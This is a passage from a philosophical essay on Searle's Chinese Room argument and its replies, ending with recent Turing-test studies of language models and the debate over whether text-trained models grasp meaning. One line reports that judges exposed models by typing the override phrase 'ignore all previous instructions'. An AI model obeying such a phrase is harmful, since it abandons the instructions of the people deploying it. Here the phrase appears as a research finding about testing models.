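Suppose the principle is false and a silicon copy of someone's brain would have no experiences. Surgeons could turn the person into the copy by replacing neurons with chips, one at a time. The first chip needs tiny converters to exchange signals with the living cells around it. When surgeons replace a neighboring cell, the two chips can communicate directly. At the end only chips remain and, by assumption, there is no experience, so experience must have disappeared along the way.

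If experience had disappeared all at once, surgeons could make a whole field of it come and go by swapping a single neuron and its chip, and the point in the process where this happened would be arbitrary. The alternative is that experience fades. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway through the process and watching a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences tepid pink and murky brown. He complains of a throbbing headache but has only the mildest twinge. Some patients who have gone blind also insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired. Joe is wrong about almost everything he experiences even though his reasoning is intact.

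Searle gave a different account of such a patient in 1992, in which the patient notices that he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's brain could produce these new beliefs, because the remaining neurons are behaving just as they would have if he had noticed nothing, and Searle presumably doesn't think that the chips are producing his alarm. The reply is especially strong against Searle because he regards mental states as biological states that have effects, and the patient's alarm would have no effect, even on his own neurons.

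Chalmers thought he had an even stronger argument. If silicon makes a difference to experience, then at some point in the process experience should differ noticeably between two stages that differ in no more than a tenth of the brain. Surgeons could install a silicon copy of that tenth as a backup and add a switch. Each time they flipped it, an apple might change from looking red to looking blue to the patient, and he would notice nothing, however closely he paid attention.

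Chalmers accepts that experience could fade gradually, and argues that people like Joe are implausible in their own right. His arguments don't assume that small changes never add up, though they may look like the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, so that even one grain is a heap.

### From the brain to the room

The replacements do not have to be chips. Chalmers supposes that a tiny homunculus takes over from each neuron, or a person of normal size with a radio link to the body. Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind*, remarks that he would not expect his own experience to change radically if a small conscious homunculus replaced one of his neurons. For a Chinese speaker, the process would go like this:

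1. Homunculi replace her neurons one by one, until a crowd like Block's nation is running her body.
2. The homunculi begin to double up. One of them takes over a neighbor's work and keeps a written record of the state of each neuron he is responsible for.
3. They go on doubling up until one homunculus remains, with a huge stack of records and rules for updating them.

At the end, a single worker handles marks on paper according to rules, much as Searle's operator does. If the Chinese speaker's experiences survive, they do not belong to the worker, who plays only the role of "demon" that Chalmers gave the operator.

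This gives supporters of the virtual-mind reply a reason to think that there is a mind in the room besides the operator's, because the process starts with a person who plainly has one. Cole's argument could not give them such a reason. But it applies only to programs that copy a brain's organization in fine detail, not to SAM or to a program that gives a native speaker's answers in some other way.

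A defender of Searle thinks that the Chinese speaker understands at the start and that nothing does at the end. He has to reject a step somewhere, and each choice has a price:

| Where he objects | What he has to accept |
|---|---|
| Nothing except a neuron can do a neuron's job | The process cannot begin, but water pipes cannot reproduce the brain's organization either |
| Understanding disappears with one particular neuron | Nature contains a sudden break at an arbitrary point |
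| It fades and she doesn't notice | A rational, attentive person can be wrong about nearly everything in her own mind |
| It fades and she notices | Her alarm has no effect on anything she says or on how any neuron fires |
| It disappears as the homunculi double up | Chips, or a crowd of people, could have understood Chinese |

The least extravagant choice is to deny that anything other than a neuron can do a neuron's job. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that this denial is compatible with Chalmers's principle, since the laws of nature may allow only neurons and similar cells to have the organization that consciousness requires. Whether they do is a scientific question. But the defender could then no longer use Searle's example of the water pipes, which were supposed to have the brain's formal structure and lack only its causal powers.

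Searle might do better to object to the doubling up of homunculi, because he never ruled out a mind made of silicon. In the crowd, each worker acts on the others directly, whereas a written record does nothing until the last homunculus gets to it. Chalmers says only that experience survives *if* the marks on paper preserve the causal organization, and one can doubt that they do. Sprevak similarly doubts that one person can run a program that needs many simultaneous processes. This objection still leaves Searle with a serious problem, because the chips and the crowd were chosen only for doing what the neurons did. If that is enough for understanding, his verdict on the water pipes is hard to defend.

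Chalmers's argument is about experience, and someone might hold that understanding is easier to lose without noticing. People often think they understand a word better than they do. But their mistakes tend to show in what they say, or would if they were asked the right questions. Pylyshyn's patient could answer every question about hamburgers as well as before, and give her reasons, while meaning nothing by any of it.

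### The combination reply

The combination reply, which Searle labeled "Berkeley and Stanford", combines the earlier proposals. Its supporters imagine a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull. The computer's program copies all the synapses of a human brain, and the robot behaves exactly like a human being. Supporters think that if we judge the whole robot and not just the computer, we would surely have to say it has beliefs and desires. Georges Rey, among others, has found this reasonable.

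Searle answered this reply by saying that a robot would seem to have a mind only until we learned how it worked. He thought our first impression would come from how the robot looked and acted, and would have nothing to do with its brain-shaped computer or copied synapses. Once we could explain its behavior by a formal program, we would no longer need to assume that something inside it produced mental states.

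This prediction about what people would do may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions an episode of *The Twilight Zone*, described by Steven Pinker, in which a man falls in love with an android despite knowing from the start that she is one. He could be mistaken. The more serious problem is that a complete account of a human brain might also explain everything a person does without mentioning beliefs. Kurzweil made this point by applying Searle's argument to the brain, which works by adjusting concentrations of neurotransmitters that are meaningless in themselves. We wouldn't stop crediting people with minds if neuroscientists completed such an account, so explaining the robot's behavior by its program can't be enough to show that it has no mind.

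Searle can answer that we know brains produce minds but do not know that programs do. That is a fair reason to be more suspicious of an unfamiliar robot than of a neighbor, but it is harder to apply to Otto once his last neuron has failed and a program does the work of his whole brain. Searle's answer to the combination reply implies that Otto's wife should stop believing he understands her as soon as she learns about the program, even if he has answered her in the same way throughout his illness and neither of them can name a day on which anything changed.

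## The other-minds reply

Supporters of the other-minds reply, which Searle labeled "Yale", argue that our only evidence that other people understand Chinese is their behavior. Since a computer could in principle pass the same behavioral tests, they conclude that anyone who credits people with understanding must also credit the computer.

Searle thought the reply missed the point and answered it in a single paragraph. He wrote that the problem was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows that they have them. He held that what he attributes couldn't be just computational processes and their output, because those can exist without the mental state. He added that scientists who study the mind take it for granted that mental states exist and can be known, just as physicists do with physical objects.

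Searle was right to separate the question of how we detect understanding from the question of what understanding is. Smoke is good evidence of fire, but fire doesn't consist of smoke, and a theater can make smoke without a fire. Fluent Chinese could likewise be good evidence of understanding without being understanding itself. Searle can therefore accept his neighbor's answers as evidence of understanding and reject the room's without becoming a skeptic about other people.

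The separation also helps Searle's opponents, who no longer have to claim that understanding is just behavior. They can let him define what he is attributing, then ask why the same evidence supports attributing it in one case but not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he accepts speech as enough evidence of understanding in humans but not in anything with a different biology, so he needs to explain why. His short answer relies on the room being a case of computation without understanding, which anyone who thinks the system or a virtual mind understands Chinese will deny.

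### Dogs and Martians

Searle based his explanation on a contrast between robots and dogs. Dogs behave as if they had minds and are made of much the same stuff as we are. He argued that once we know a robot runs on a formal program, the program explains its behavior and the material makes no difference.

Being made of similar material is weaker evidence of understanding than this suggests. Searle and a native speaker of Chinese have the same kind of brain, and we find out which of them understands Chinese by listening to them. We may be able to learn from the material what sort of thing can have a mind, but we still rely on behavior to learn what a particular mind understands.

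The problem would be more pressing if visitors from another planet learned Chinese and joined in conversations. People would credit them with understanding long before anyone knew what was in their heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that waiting for a brain scan or a post-mortem might be risky because it could offend them.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined Martians who behave just as humans do. The two species trade, write for each other's journals and enjoy each other's movies. Then their psychologists discover that Martian minds work differently, as if designed with other engineering choices. One design might reason directly with English sentences, while another might first translate them into a logical notation. Block thought that denying the Martians intelligence for this reason would be "crude human chauvinism".

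Searle could agree, since he had written that Martians might have intentionality even though their brains were made of different stuff. But he would have to stop attributing intentionality to them if their brains turned out to produce this behavior solely by running a program. He could compare this to finding out that a ventriloquist's dummy doesn't talk. Facts about the inside of a thing can overturn a judgment based on its behavior. The dummy's conversation, though, is explained by another mind, the ventriloquist's, whereas inside the Martian we would find only a program.

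### A machine that looks up its replies

Block rejected chauvinism, but he also denied that behavior is enough for intelligence. He defended what he called psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could respond alike in every possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

Block began with the problem that human judges can be fooled. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's conversation program, looked for keywords and answered a remark about someone's father with a line such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore replaced the judge with a stricter standard that requires a machine to be disposed to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might say. He then described a machine that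 would meet this standard without, in his view, having any intelligence.

The machine stores every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, it finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After the second remark, it finds one that begins with everything said so far, and it continues in this way until the hour is up. A table of the same kind could replace the miniature rulebook, provided nobody asks about anything except eating and paying:

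| Story slip | Question slip | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 点来好付 | 吃了吗 | 吃了 |
| 点来好付 | 付了吗 | 付了 |
| 点来焦走 | 吃了吗 | 没吃 |
| 点来焦走 | 付了吗 | 没付 |

With this table, the operator only finds the right row and copies out its last entry. He no longer works anything out on a strip of paper, because the programmers did all the work when they wrote the table.

Real conversation would need a much bigger table. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, estimates its size for conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. People can say 100 words in less than a minute, but there are 10<sup>400</sup> such strings of words, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, 10<sup>100</sup> conversations would remain, which is still more than the number of atoms.

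Block's table could never actually exist, but it still refutes the definition he was attacking, because one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. The other-minds reply, however, is about evidence, so it matters what could really have produced the behavior. Someone who has had a long and varied conversation can be sure that the other party was not a table.

Choi adds that a rulebook with a finite number of pages must contain general procedures, since a questioner can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. The size of the table is a better argument, because even native speakers give up on long enough numbers. Choi then defines knowing a subject as being able to produce unlimited independent answers from a fixed set of instructions. By this definition, a program that multiplies numbers of any length knows multiplication. Searle could accept the definition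 and still deny that the program understands what numbers are, since he never doubted that programs can give correct answers.

Block's machine doesn't support Searle's own conclusion either. A computationalist can agree that internal processing matters and say that looking up replies is the wrong kind. Block was also arguing against functionalists who would still credit a friend with a mind after finding his head full of homunculi, reasoning that internal differences don't matter if they leave behavior unchanged. The machine undermines that reason, but the functionalists have a better one, which is that the homunculi, unlike a lookup table, reproduce the organization of the friend's brain.

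Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, rejects Block's diagnosis. He agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but he attributes this to its linguistic behavior and not to its internal process. Since Block stipulated that the machine's replies are those of an intelligent person, Ben-Yami needs an account on which linguistic behavior includes more than the replies.

### A definition that someone could test

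Herbert Simon, whose early claims about computers Searle had cited, answered him in a 2002 paper with Eisenstadt, "A Chinese Room that Understands". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they accepted that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. They defended "empirical strong AI", the thesis only that a computer can be programmed to convincingly satisfy our ordinary criteria for understanding. They argued that nobody could settle the matter without a definition of "understand" that provides a test.

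Simon and Eisenstadt's definition of understanding drew on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. To understand a word is to use its intension, which is roughly whatever determines what the word applies to. For "hamburger", this could be a procedure that distinguishes hamburgers from bagels. They argued that three existing programs understood words, because the programs learned intensions by associating words with things they detected through sensory input. Researchers can read a program to see which procedure it uses, but they can't do this with a person. Simon and Eisenstadt therefore thought it was easier to establish that a machine understands than that a human does, and called the evidence overwhelming.

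This test has an advantage over the Turing test because it would expose a lookup table. But a definition can make a question testable by turning it into a different question. A vending machine has a procedure for telling quarters from dimes, but hardly anyone would say that it understands the word "quarter". Simon and Eisenstadt could require more than one such procedure, but they would then have to say how many would be enough. Still, it is fair for them to demand a test from Searle, who offered none for whether an unfamiliar machine has the causal powers he considered necessary.

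### Language models take the Turing test

When Searle wrote, no program could have passed a serious Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, report that some now do. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, then had to say which was the person. The participants, 126 psychology students and 158 people from an online research panel, took turns as judge and as the person in 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Another 205 people from the panel later played 396 fifteen-minute games.

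Some of the language models had instructions to play a particular character, an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Others had only background information and the instruction to convince the judge that they were human. The table gives the share of games in which the judge picked the program as the human, which would be 50 percent if judges were guessing:

| Program | Five-minute games | Fifteen-minute games |
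|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a character | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with a character | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with a character | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without one | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without one | 21% | – |

The judges could tell ELIZA from a person most of the time, so they were not just guessing. But they made small talk in 61 percent of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The most successful judges typed nonsense or commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen suggest that experts, or judges with an incentive to be right, might do better.

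*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, 2025) had reported the opposite result with GPT-4. In games without a time limit, only one participant mistook the model for the human. Participants needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin suspected that shorter limits explained other researchers' positive results. The fifteen-minute games make this explanation less likely for newer models.

A Finnish experiment also counts against it. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) preregistered their expectation that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail in Finnish, which makes up much less of a model's training text than English does. They had the model write its own instructions for passing as human. The games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on style were wrong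 more often than right, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. With so few judges, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

These results don't count for or against Searle. An observation can support one theory over another only if it is more likely when the first is true. Believers in strong AI expected machines to pass the Turing test, and Searle assumed from the start that nobody could distinguish the room's answers from a native speaker's.

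The judges were also deciding who was human, which is a different question from who understands. They chose GPT-4.5 over a person in 73 percent of its games, but nobody inferred that those people understood less English than the program. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Researchers would need other evidence, perhaps from inside the model, to find out whether it understands.

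### From understanding to consciousness

Searle's view of what we attribute to other people became more demanding. In 1980 he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding or intentionality. In a 2010 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, he wrote that the room had shown that running a program was not enough for "consciousness or intentionality".

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support the claim about consciousness. When Schank said that his programs understood stories, he need not have believed that they had experiences. Someone might hold that a program can understand Chinese without being conscious, or that a robot could be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. To people who hold such views, Searle seems to have shifted from the question of understanding to the question of consciousness.

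Searle can answer that he was making explicit what understanding had always involved. The philosopher Terry Horgan agreed with him in 2013, arguing that original intentionality requires inner states that feel like something. But this requirement makes it harder to know who understands. People say that toddlers and dogs understand some words, and they don't first decide what a toddler's or a dog's experience is like.

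In a stranger example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer "12", but you consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If understanding depends on the experience, you misunderstood the question, though nobody who heard your answer would think so. Moravec, who supports the other-minds reply, avoids this difficulty by explaining consciousness in terms of abilities. We regard other people as able to attribute mental states, and we then attribute such states to ourselves. He considers this self-representation central to consciousness, and a suitably programmed computer could have it too.

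Tying understanding to consciousness also leads to an objection from evolution. A philosophical "zombie" is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. On Searle's later view, a zombie that spoke fluent English would not understand it. But no predator, mate or tribe member could tell the zombie from a person, so natural selection could not have favored the one that understood, and understanding in Searle's sense seems to have no effect on anything.

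This objection is weaker than it looks. Searle claims that something without understanding could give the same answers, which does not imply that understanding does nothing in people. A mechanical pump can do the work of a heart, but hearts still evolved because they pump blood. Likewise, human brains may have come to produce sensible speech through understanding, even if a program can produce it another way. Searle can therefore explain why evolution favored understanding, but he still can't tell from conversation alone whether a fluent stranger has it.

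## The charge that the room misleads intuition

Searle assumed that the room's conversation was perfect, so he couldn't base his verdict on it. He relied instead on imagining the operator's work, which many critics think was his mistake. In his 1980 commentary, Dennett called the room an "intuition pump", a term he coined while discussing Searle's argument with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. An intuition pump is a thought experiment that a philosopher tells in several variations to draw the same judgment from the audience each time. Dennett enjoyed using them and thought them good for teaching, but he doubted that they often lead to discoveries, and he complained that Searle had told his in a misleading way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett still considered the argument "clearly a fallacious and misleading" one in 2013.

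### Changing one feature at a time

Hofstadter and Dennett reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981), where Hofstadter compared the story's features to knobs on a machine and suggested changing the set-up's size, speed and material, and who does the work. If changing one feature changes the verdict on whether the room understands, that feature was helping to produce the verdict. Crane's robot reply changes another feature by giving the room a body. He told the New Statesman (2024) that once the room has legs, a nose, hands and ears, its inability to understand starts to seem "less obvious".

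| Feature | Searle's setting | New setting | Likely effect on the intuition that nothing understands Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A room | Small enough to fit in a skull | Weaker, since the thing answering is now the size of a brain |
| Speed | About one step a second | A billion steps a second | Weaker, since the answers now come as fast as a person's |
| Material | Paper | Water pipes | About the same |
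| Material | Paper | Neurons in a human head | Reversed |
| Worker | One person | A hundred trillion people | Disputed: Kurzweil thought the crowd would know Chinese, and Searle would disagree |
| Body | None | Legs, a nose, hands and ears | Weaker, according to Crane |

None of these changes teaches the operator any Chinese. He won't learn what 汉堡 means by working faster, in a smaller room or with pipes instead of paper. Only our judgment about whether the whole arrangement understands Chinese varies, and Searle needs that judgment to refute strong AI. That judgment is less secure if it depends on size, which hardly anyone thinks is relevant to understanding. The change to neurons is a special case, because we already know that people understand languages and don't have to rely on intuition.

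Searle's story may also have helped his opponents by giving the operator knowledge and desires that an ordinary computer lacks. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) points out that the operator understands his English instructions, wants to learn Chinese and knows that it is a language. There is even less reason to expect understanding from a computer without these advantages. Boden's complaint that readers adopt the operator's point of view could also be right, because a reader might credit him with more than a processor has and still overlook the rest of the room.

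### A rulebook that can explain a joke

Dennett's main complaint was that Searle draws attention away from the program's complexity. Someone who pictures the operator with a few rules and a stack of cards will naturally think that nothing there understands Chinese, but so few rules couldn't support the conversation Searle describes.

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett supposed that someone tells the room a joke. In the joke, a man asks a genie for a pint of beer, discovers that the glass refills itself as he drinks, and uses his second wish to ask for another. To explain the joke, a program would have to work out that the man has no use for a second glass. It would also need to know something about beer, wishes and greed, and to remember what it had already said. Dennett acknowledged that Searle never denied that programs could have all this structure, but thought Searle "simply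 discourages us from attending to it".

Searle could reply that a longer rulebook only gives the operator more shapes to match. Complexity is not enough by itself, since a weather simulation can be extremely complex and nobody thinks it understands rain. Dennett therefore needs the right kind of complexity, and a functionalist and Searle will disagree about whether any kind is right. But Dennett concluded only that once we imagine the program properly, it is "no longer obvious" that nothing in the room understands the joke, which is enough to weaken an argument that depends on this being obvious.

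### Slow thinking

An operator who carries out one step a second and never sleeps needs almost 32 years to do what a processor performing a billion steps a second does in one second. Dennett and Pinker both thought this slowness mattered, but for different reasons.

In "Fast Thinking" (1987), Dennett argued that intelligence requires speed. An animal that takes a year to work out that a tiger is approaching is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complex its reasoning. On this view, we may be right that the room isn't intelligent, but it doesn't follow that a fast computer running the same program isn't either. Pinker thought the room's slowness only distorts our judgment, as the magnet's slowness does in the Churchlands' luminous room.

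Maudlin, whose machine made of water buckets would also be very slow, replied that extreme slowness does not violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. For understanding, his position is more plausible than Dennett's, because a person who answers letters once a month can still understand them. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

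Psychologists have found some evidence for the kind of bias Pinker suspected. In four studies reported in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner found that people were more likely to attribute mental states to animals, robots and animations that moved at about human speed than to those that moved faster or slower. This bias might help explain why a slow room seems mindless, but it would also make people underrate a computer that worked much faster than a brain.

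The effect may not be specific to minds. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler showed people videos of someone walking at a slow, average or fast speed. Viewers rated those walking at the average speed more favorably in general, so a normal speed may simply make a good impression. Both papers are about visible movement, and people might react differently to a long wait for a written answer.

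Searle could avoid the dispute by letting the operator work a billion times faster, and the operator would still have no idea what he was writing about. Like the other details of the thought experiment that can be varied, speed affects what we think of the system much more than what we think of the operator.

### Understanding without knowing it

Most critics accept that the operator understands no Chinese, but Larry Hauser questioned this in 2002. Searle had written, "it seems to me quite obvious that I understand nothing", and Hauser objected that it doesn't follow that he really understands nothing. He compared Searle's inference to Descartes's argument that he could exist without his body because he could clearly imagine doing so. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but the operator's situation is far from normal, so he might understand Chinese without the usual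 awareness of it.

*Demolishing Searle's Chinese Room* makes a similar point about the operator who has memorized the rulebook. His inability to speak Chinese inside the room was a good reason to deny that he understood it. Since he can produce fluent Chinese by himself outdoors, Searle needs another reason to deny that he understands the language.

Searle could defend the intuition that the operator doesn't understand Chinese by pointing to how the operator behaves. Suppose a slip reads 着火了 ("there's a fire"). Following the rules, the operator writes 快跑 ("run!"), hands it out and stays at his desk while the building burns. If he understood the warning without knowing that he did, we would expect it to affect him, perhaps by making him uneasy or sending him to the door. But his Chinese answers have no connection with his fears, plans or beliefs. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal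 reasoning won't fix it* (2020) compares his responses to the same joke in Chinese and in English. He may laugh at the English one, but after the Chinese one he can only write down what the rules require, even if that is 哈哈 ("ha ha").

This answers Hauser well without requiring Searle to assume that people always know their own minds. But it isn't evidence against a virtual mind in the room, since nobody expects such a mind to make the operator run or laugh.

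Searle's more ambitious answer was to appeal to consciousness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he told his critics in 1980 to "always insist on the first-person point of view", and he came to identify thought with conscious thought. If understanding has to be conscious, then the operator doesn't understand Chinese, because he has no experience of understanding it. But functionalists don't accept that understanding has to be conscious, and Dennett thought Searle's maxim showed a tendency toward dualism. Searle has a better answer in the fire example, which functionalists can also accept as evidence.

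### Whether science could overrule the intuition

In his 1980 commentary, Block wrote that Searle's argument gets its force from intuitions that certain things don't think. He argued that other considerations can sometimes override such intuitions, and that we might have to revise our concept of understanding if some computer-controlled robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people. A natural kind is a group whose members share an underlying nature, as whales do with other mammals. People had good reason to call whales fish when they saw them swimming, but biologists found that whales breathe air and nurse their young.

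Boden likewise thought that science could change our untutored intuitions about how minds depend on matter. Wakefield, developing a point of Block's, called this the essentialist objection. A computational theory of meaning is a scientific theory, supported by how much it explains, rather than an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "meaning".

Pinker thought Searle was only exploring facts about the English word "understand". In his view, people hesitate to use the word unless certain stereotypical conditions hold, and nothing scientific depends on that hesitation. To show how parochial intuitions can be, he cited a science fiction story in which aliens learn that human heads are full of meat and refuse to believe that humans think.

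Pinker's charge is unfair to Searle in one respect. The operator can use what he reads in English to order lunch or escape from a fire, but he can't do this with what he reads in Chinese. That difference would remain even if English had no word for it. The psychologist Howard Gardner, who considered the standard replies and sided with Searle, thought Searle's opponents had "unduly stretched" the word "understand".

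Block's argument is better, but it shows only that the intuition might be overruled. Biologists could overrule the intuition about whales because they had discovered what whales have in common with other mammals. We have no comparably successful theory of what understanding is. Until we do, Block's argument gives us a reason to hold the intuition about the room tentatively, but not to adopt the opposite one.

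### Conscious neurons and the score

Cole imagines conscious neurons that find it hard to believe that together they produce someone who understands English. His example pushes intuition in the opposite direction from Searle's room. One of the neurons could make Searle's argument almost word for word, including the remark that only someone in the grip of an ideology would disagree.

Searle can point out that we know Cole understands English because he is a person, and that we have no such knowledge about the room. But the operator's disbelief is still no better evidence about the system than the neurons' disbelief is about Cole.

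The philosopher Paul Thagard proposed in 2013 that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. If he is right, thought experiments like these cannot settle the dispute without another kind of evidence. He also thought that self-driving cars had refuted Searle, but this is a weak example, since Searle never denied that a program could control what a machine does.

A draw would leave Searle without his proof and his opponents without evidence that any program understands. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* similarly concludes that the belief that a symbol-handling system can understand is now in doubt and "would require positive support". I think the story alone can show little more than this.

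Searle would not have accepted a draw, because he denied that he was relying on intuition. In 1989 he wrote that formal symbols can never be enough for mental contents because "by definition" they have no meaning except what someone outside the system gives them. If his claim were true by definition, like the claim that bachelors are unmarried, nobody would need intuition to know it, and Cole's neurons and Dennett's knobs would be irrelevant.

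But this has the same weakness as his claim that the premise about syntax is a logical truth. A list of which neurons fire and when doesn't mention meaning either, but it doesn't follow that the brain's activity has none. To show that a running computer is different, Searle has to appeal again to what seems obvious about the room.

### What people judge

Adleberg (2013), in *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, offers a psychological explanation of why the room seems mindless. Adleberg argues that people rarely think of something as conscious unless they first see it as an agent. According to the theory behind this claim, we see something as an agent when it shows simple cues, such as eyes, movement, or behavior without an obvious physical cause. Searle's readers get none of these cues. They learn from the start that the room consists of an inbox, an outbox, a list of instructions and a man,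 and that these parts explain everything it does.

Adleberg then argues that how someone describes a system has no bearing on whether it is conscious, so intuitions that depend on the description are unreliable. Adleberg compares them to moral judgments, which are harsher when people smell something foul. The influence of descriptions would also explain why, as Searle predicts, we would stop attributing a mind to a robot once we learned about its program. We could do so even if the robot had a mind.

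But a description can influence people by telling them something relevant. If Searle is right, learning that a program produces the answers is like learning that a banknote is counterfeit. The cues Adleberg discusses can also mislead in the other direction, since a pair of eyes may make people see an agent where there is none. Adleberg relied on other researchers' experiments, some about free will or animated shapes. A more direct test would show two groups the same Chinese conversation in translation and tell only one group about the operator.

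There are better figures on what philosophers think. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a survey that they carried out in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the wording as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" Only a randomly chosen sixth of the participants had to answer this question, and the others could choose to. About 1,030 did so, not counting those who skipped it or said they were not familiar enough with the issue:

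| Answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or lean toward "doesn't understand" | 692 | 67.1% |
| Accept or lean toward "understands" | 184 | 17.8% |
| Other | 154 | 14.9% |

Correcting for who chose to answer changes the results by less than two percentage points. But many of the participants will have studied the argument and its replies, so their answers are not untutored intuitions. The question is also about the room, not about whether Searle's argument works. The Churchlands agreed with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese and still rejected the argument, as did many supporters of the robot reply.

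The survey also suggests that such positions are common. About 33 percent of those who answered a question on consciousness accepted or leaned toward functionalism, nearly twice the share who thought the room understands. Many functionalists therefore probably don't think it does, perhaps because they agree with Rey that an isolated room is not organized like a Chinese speaker.

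## Whether words learned from text alone can refer to things

Rey's complaint that an isolated room doesn't function like a Chinese speaker applies even more strongly to a language model that has learned only from text. The room has no senses, but the programmers who wrote its rulebook presumably knew Chinese and had eaten hamburgers. Engineers adjust a language model's weights until it predicts text well instead of writing its rules themselves, so neither the finished model nor the training process has had any contact with hamburgers. Bender and Koller (2020) pointed out this difference in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) and argued that such a model cannot learn what words mean. Their paper largely began the present debate about language models and meaning.

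### The octopus and the bear

Searle's premise was that syntax does not suffice for semantics. Bender and Koller defended a similar claim about learning:

1. A language model learns only to predict strings of text, so its only data are forms, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
2. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, namely what speakers intend to communicate with them.
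3. Forms alone do not carry enough information for a system to learn that relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller describe meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can convey. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an actual window in mind, and a listener understands the words by working out that the speaker wants it opened. A language model trained only on text receives the expressions without the intents.

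To illustrate the third premise, they imagined two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. While the conversation stays trivial, A may notice nothing. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said this about similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. A would then discover the deception, if she survived long enough.

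Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its suggestions was to take a stick, punch the bear and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They thought such problems were beyond any pure language model.

That prediction now looks wrong. Piantadosi and Hill pointed out in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that models trained to predict text were solving complex quantitative problems. *The Vector Grounding Problem* adds that models often give plausible answers about building a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller had reasoned that a system without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many replies, because people constantly find new things to say. But a network can learn general procedures from examples.

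Bender and Koller have two possible defenses. One is that companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers as well as on text, and Bender and Koller had allowed that extra data of the right kind could teach a system some meaning. The other is to give up their prediction that the octopus would fail but keep their theory of meaning. They had already said that if a program that had never seen matching sentences in two languages translated as well as one that had, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. But if the octopus can answer every message, A's emergency no longer shows that it lacks understanding. The argument then depends, like Searle's, on the judgment that something can answer perfectly well without knowing what the words mean.

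Researchers were divided about this judgment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the natural language processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense.

### Three questions about one answer

Someone who says that the octopus's messages are meaningless could be talking about the words, about what the octopus intends by them, or about whether it understands them. These can come apart in ordinary cases:

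| What produces the words | Do the words mean something? | Does it mean something by them? | Does it understand them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants whose trail happens to look like a sentence | No | No | No |
| A photocopier copying a book | Yes | No | No |
| A traveler showing a waiter a friend's note in Chinese that asks for a meal without meat | Yes | Yes | No |
| A native speaker ordering the same meal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

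When Searle's operator passes 没吃 out of the room, he doesn't understand the characters, and he means nothing by them because he doesn't know that he is answering a question. This leaves open whether the characters themselves mean "he did not eat".

### Meaning without reference

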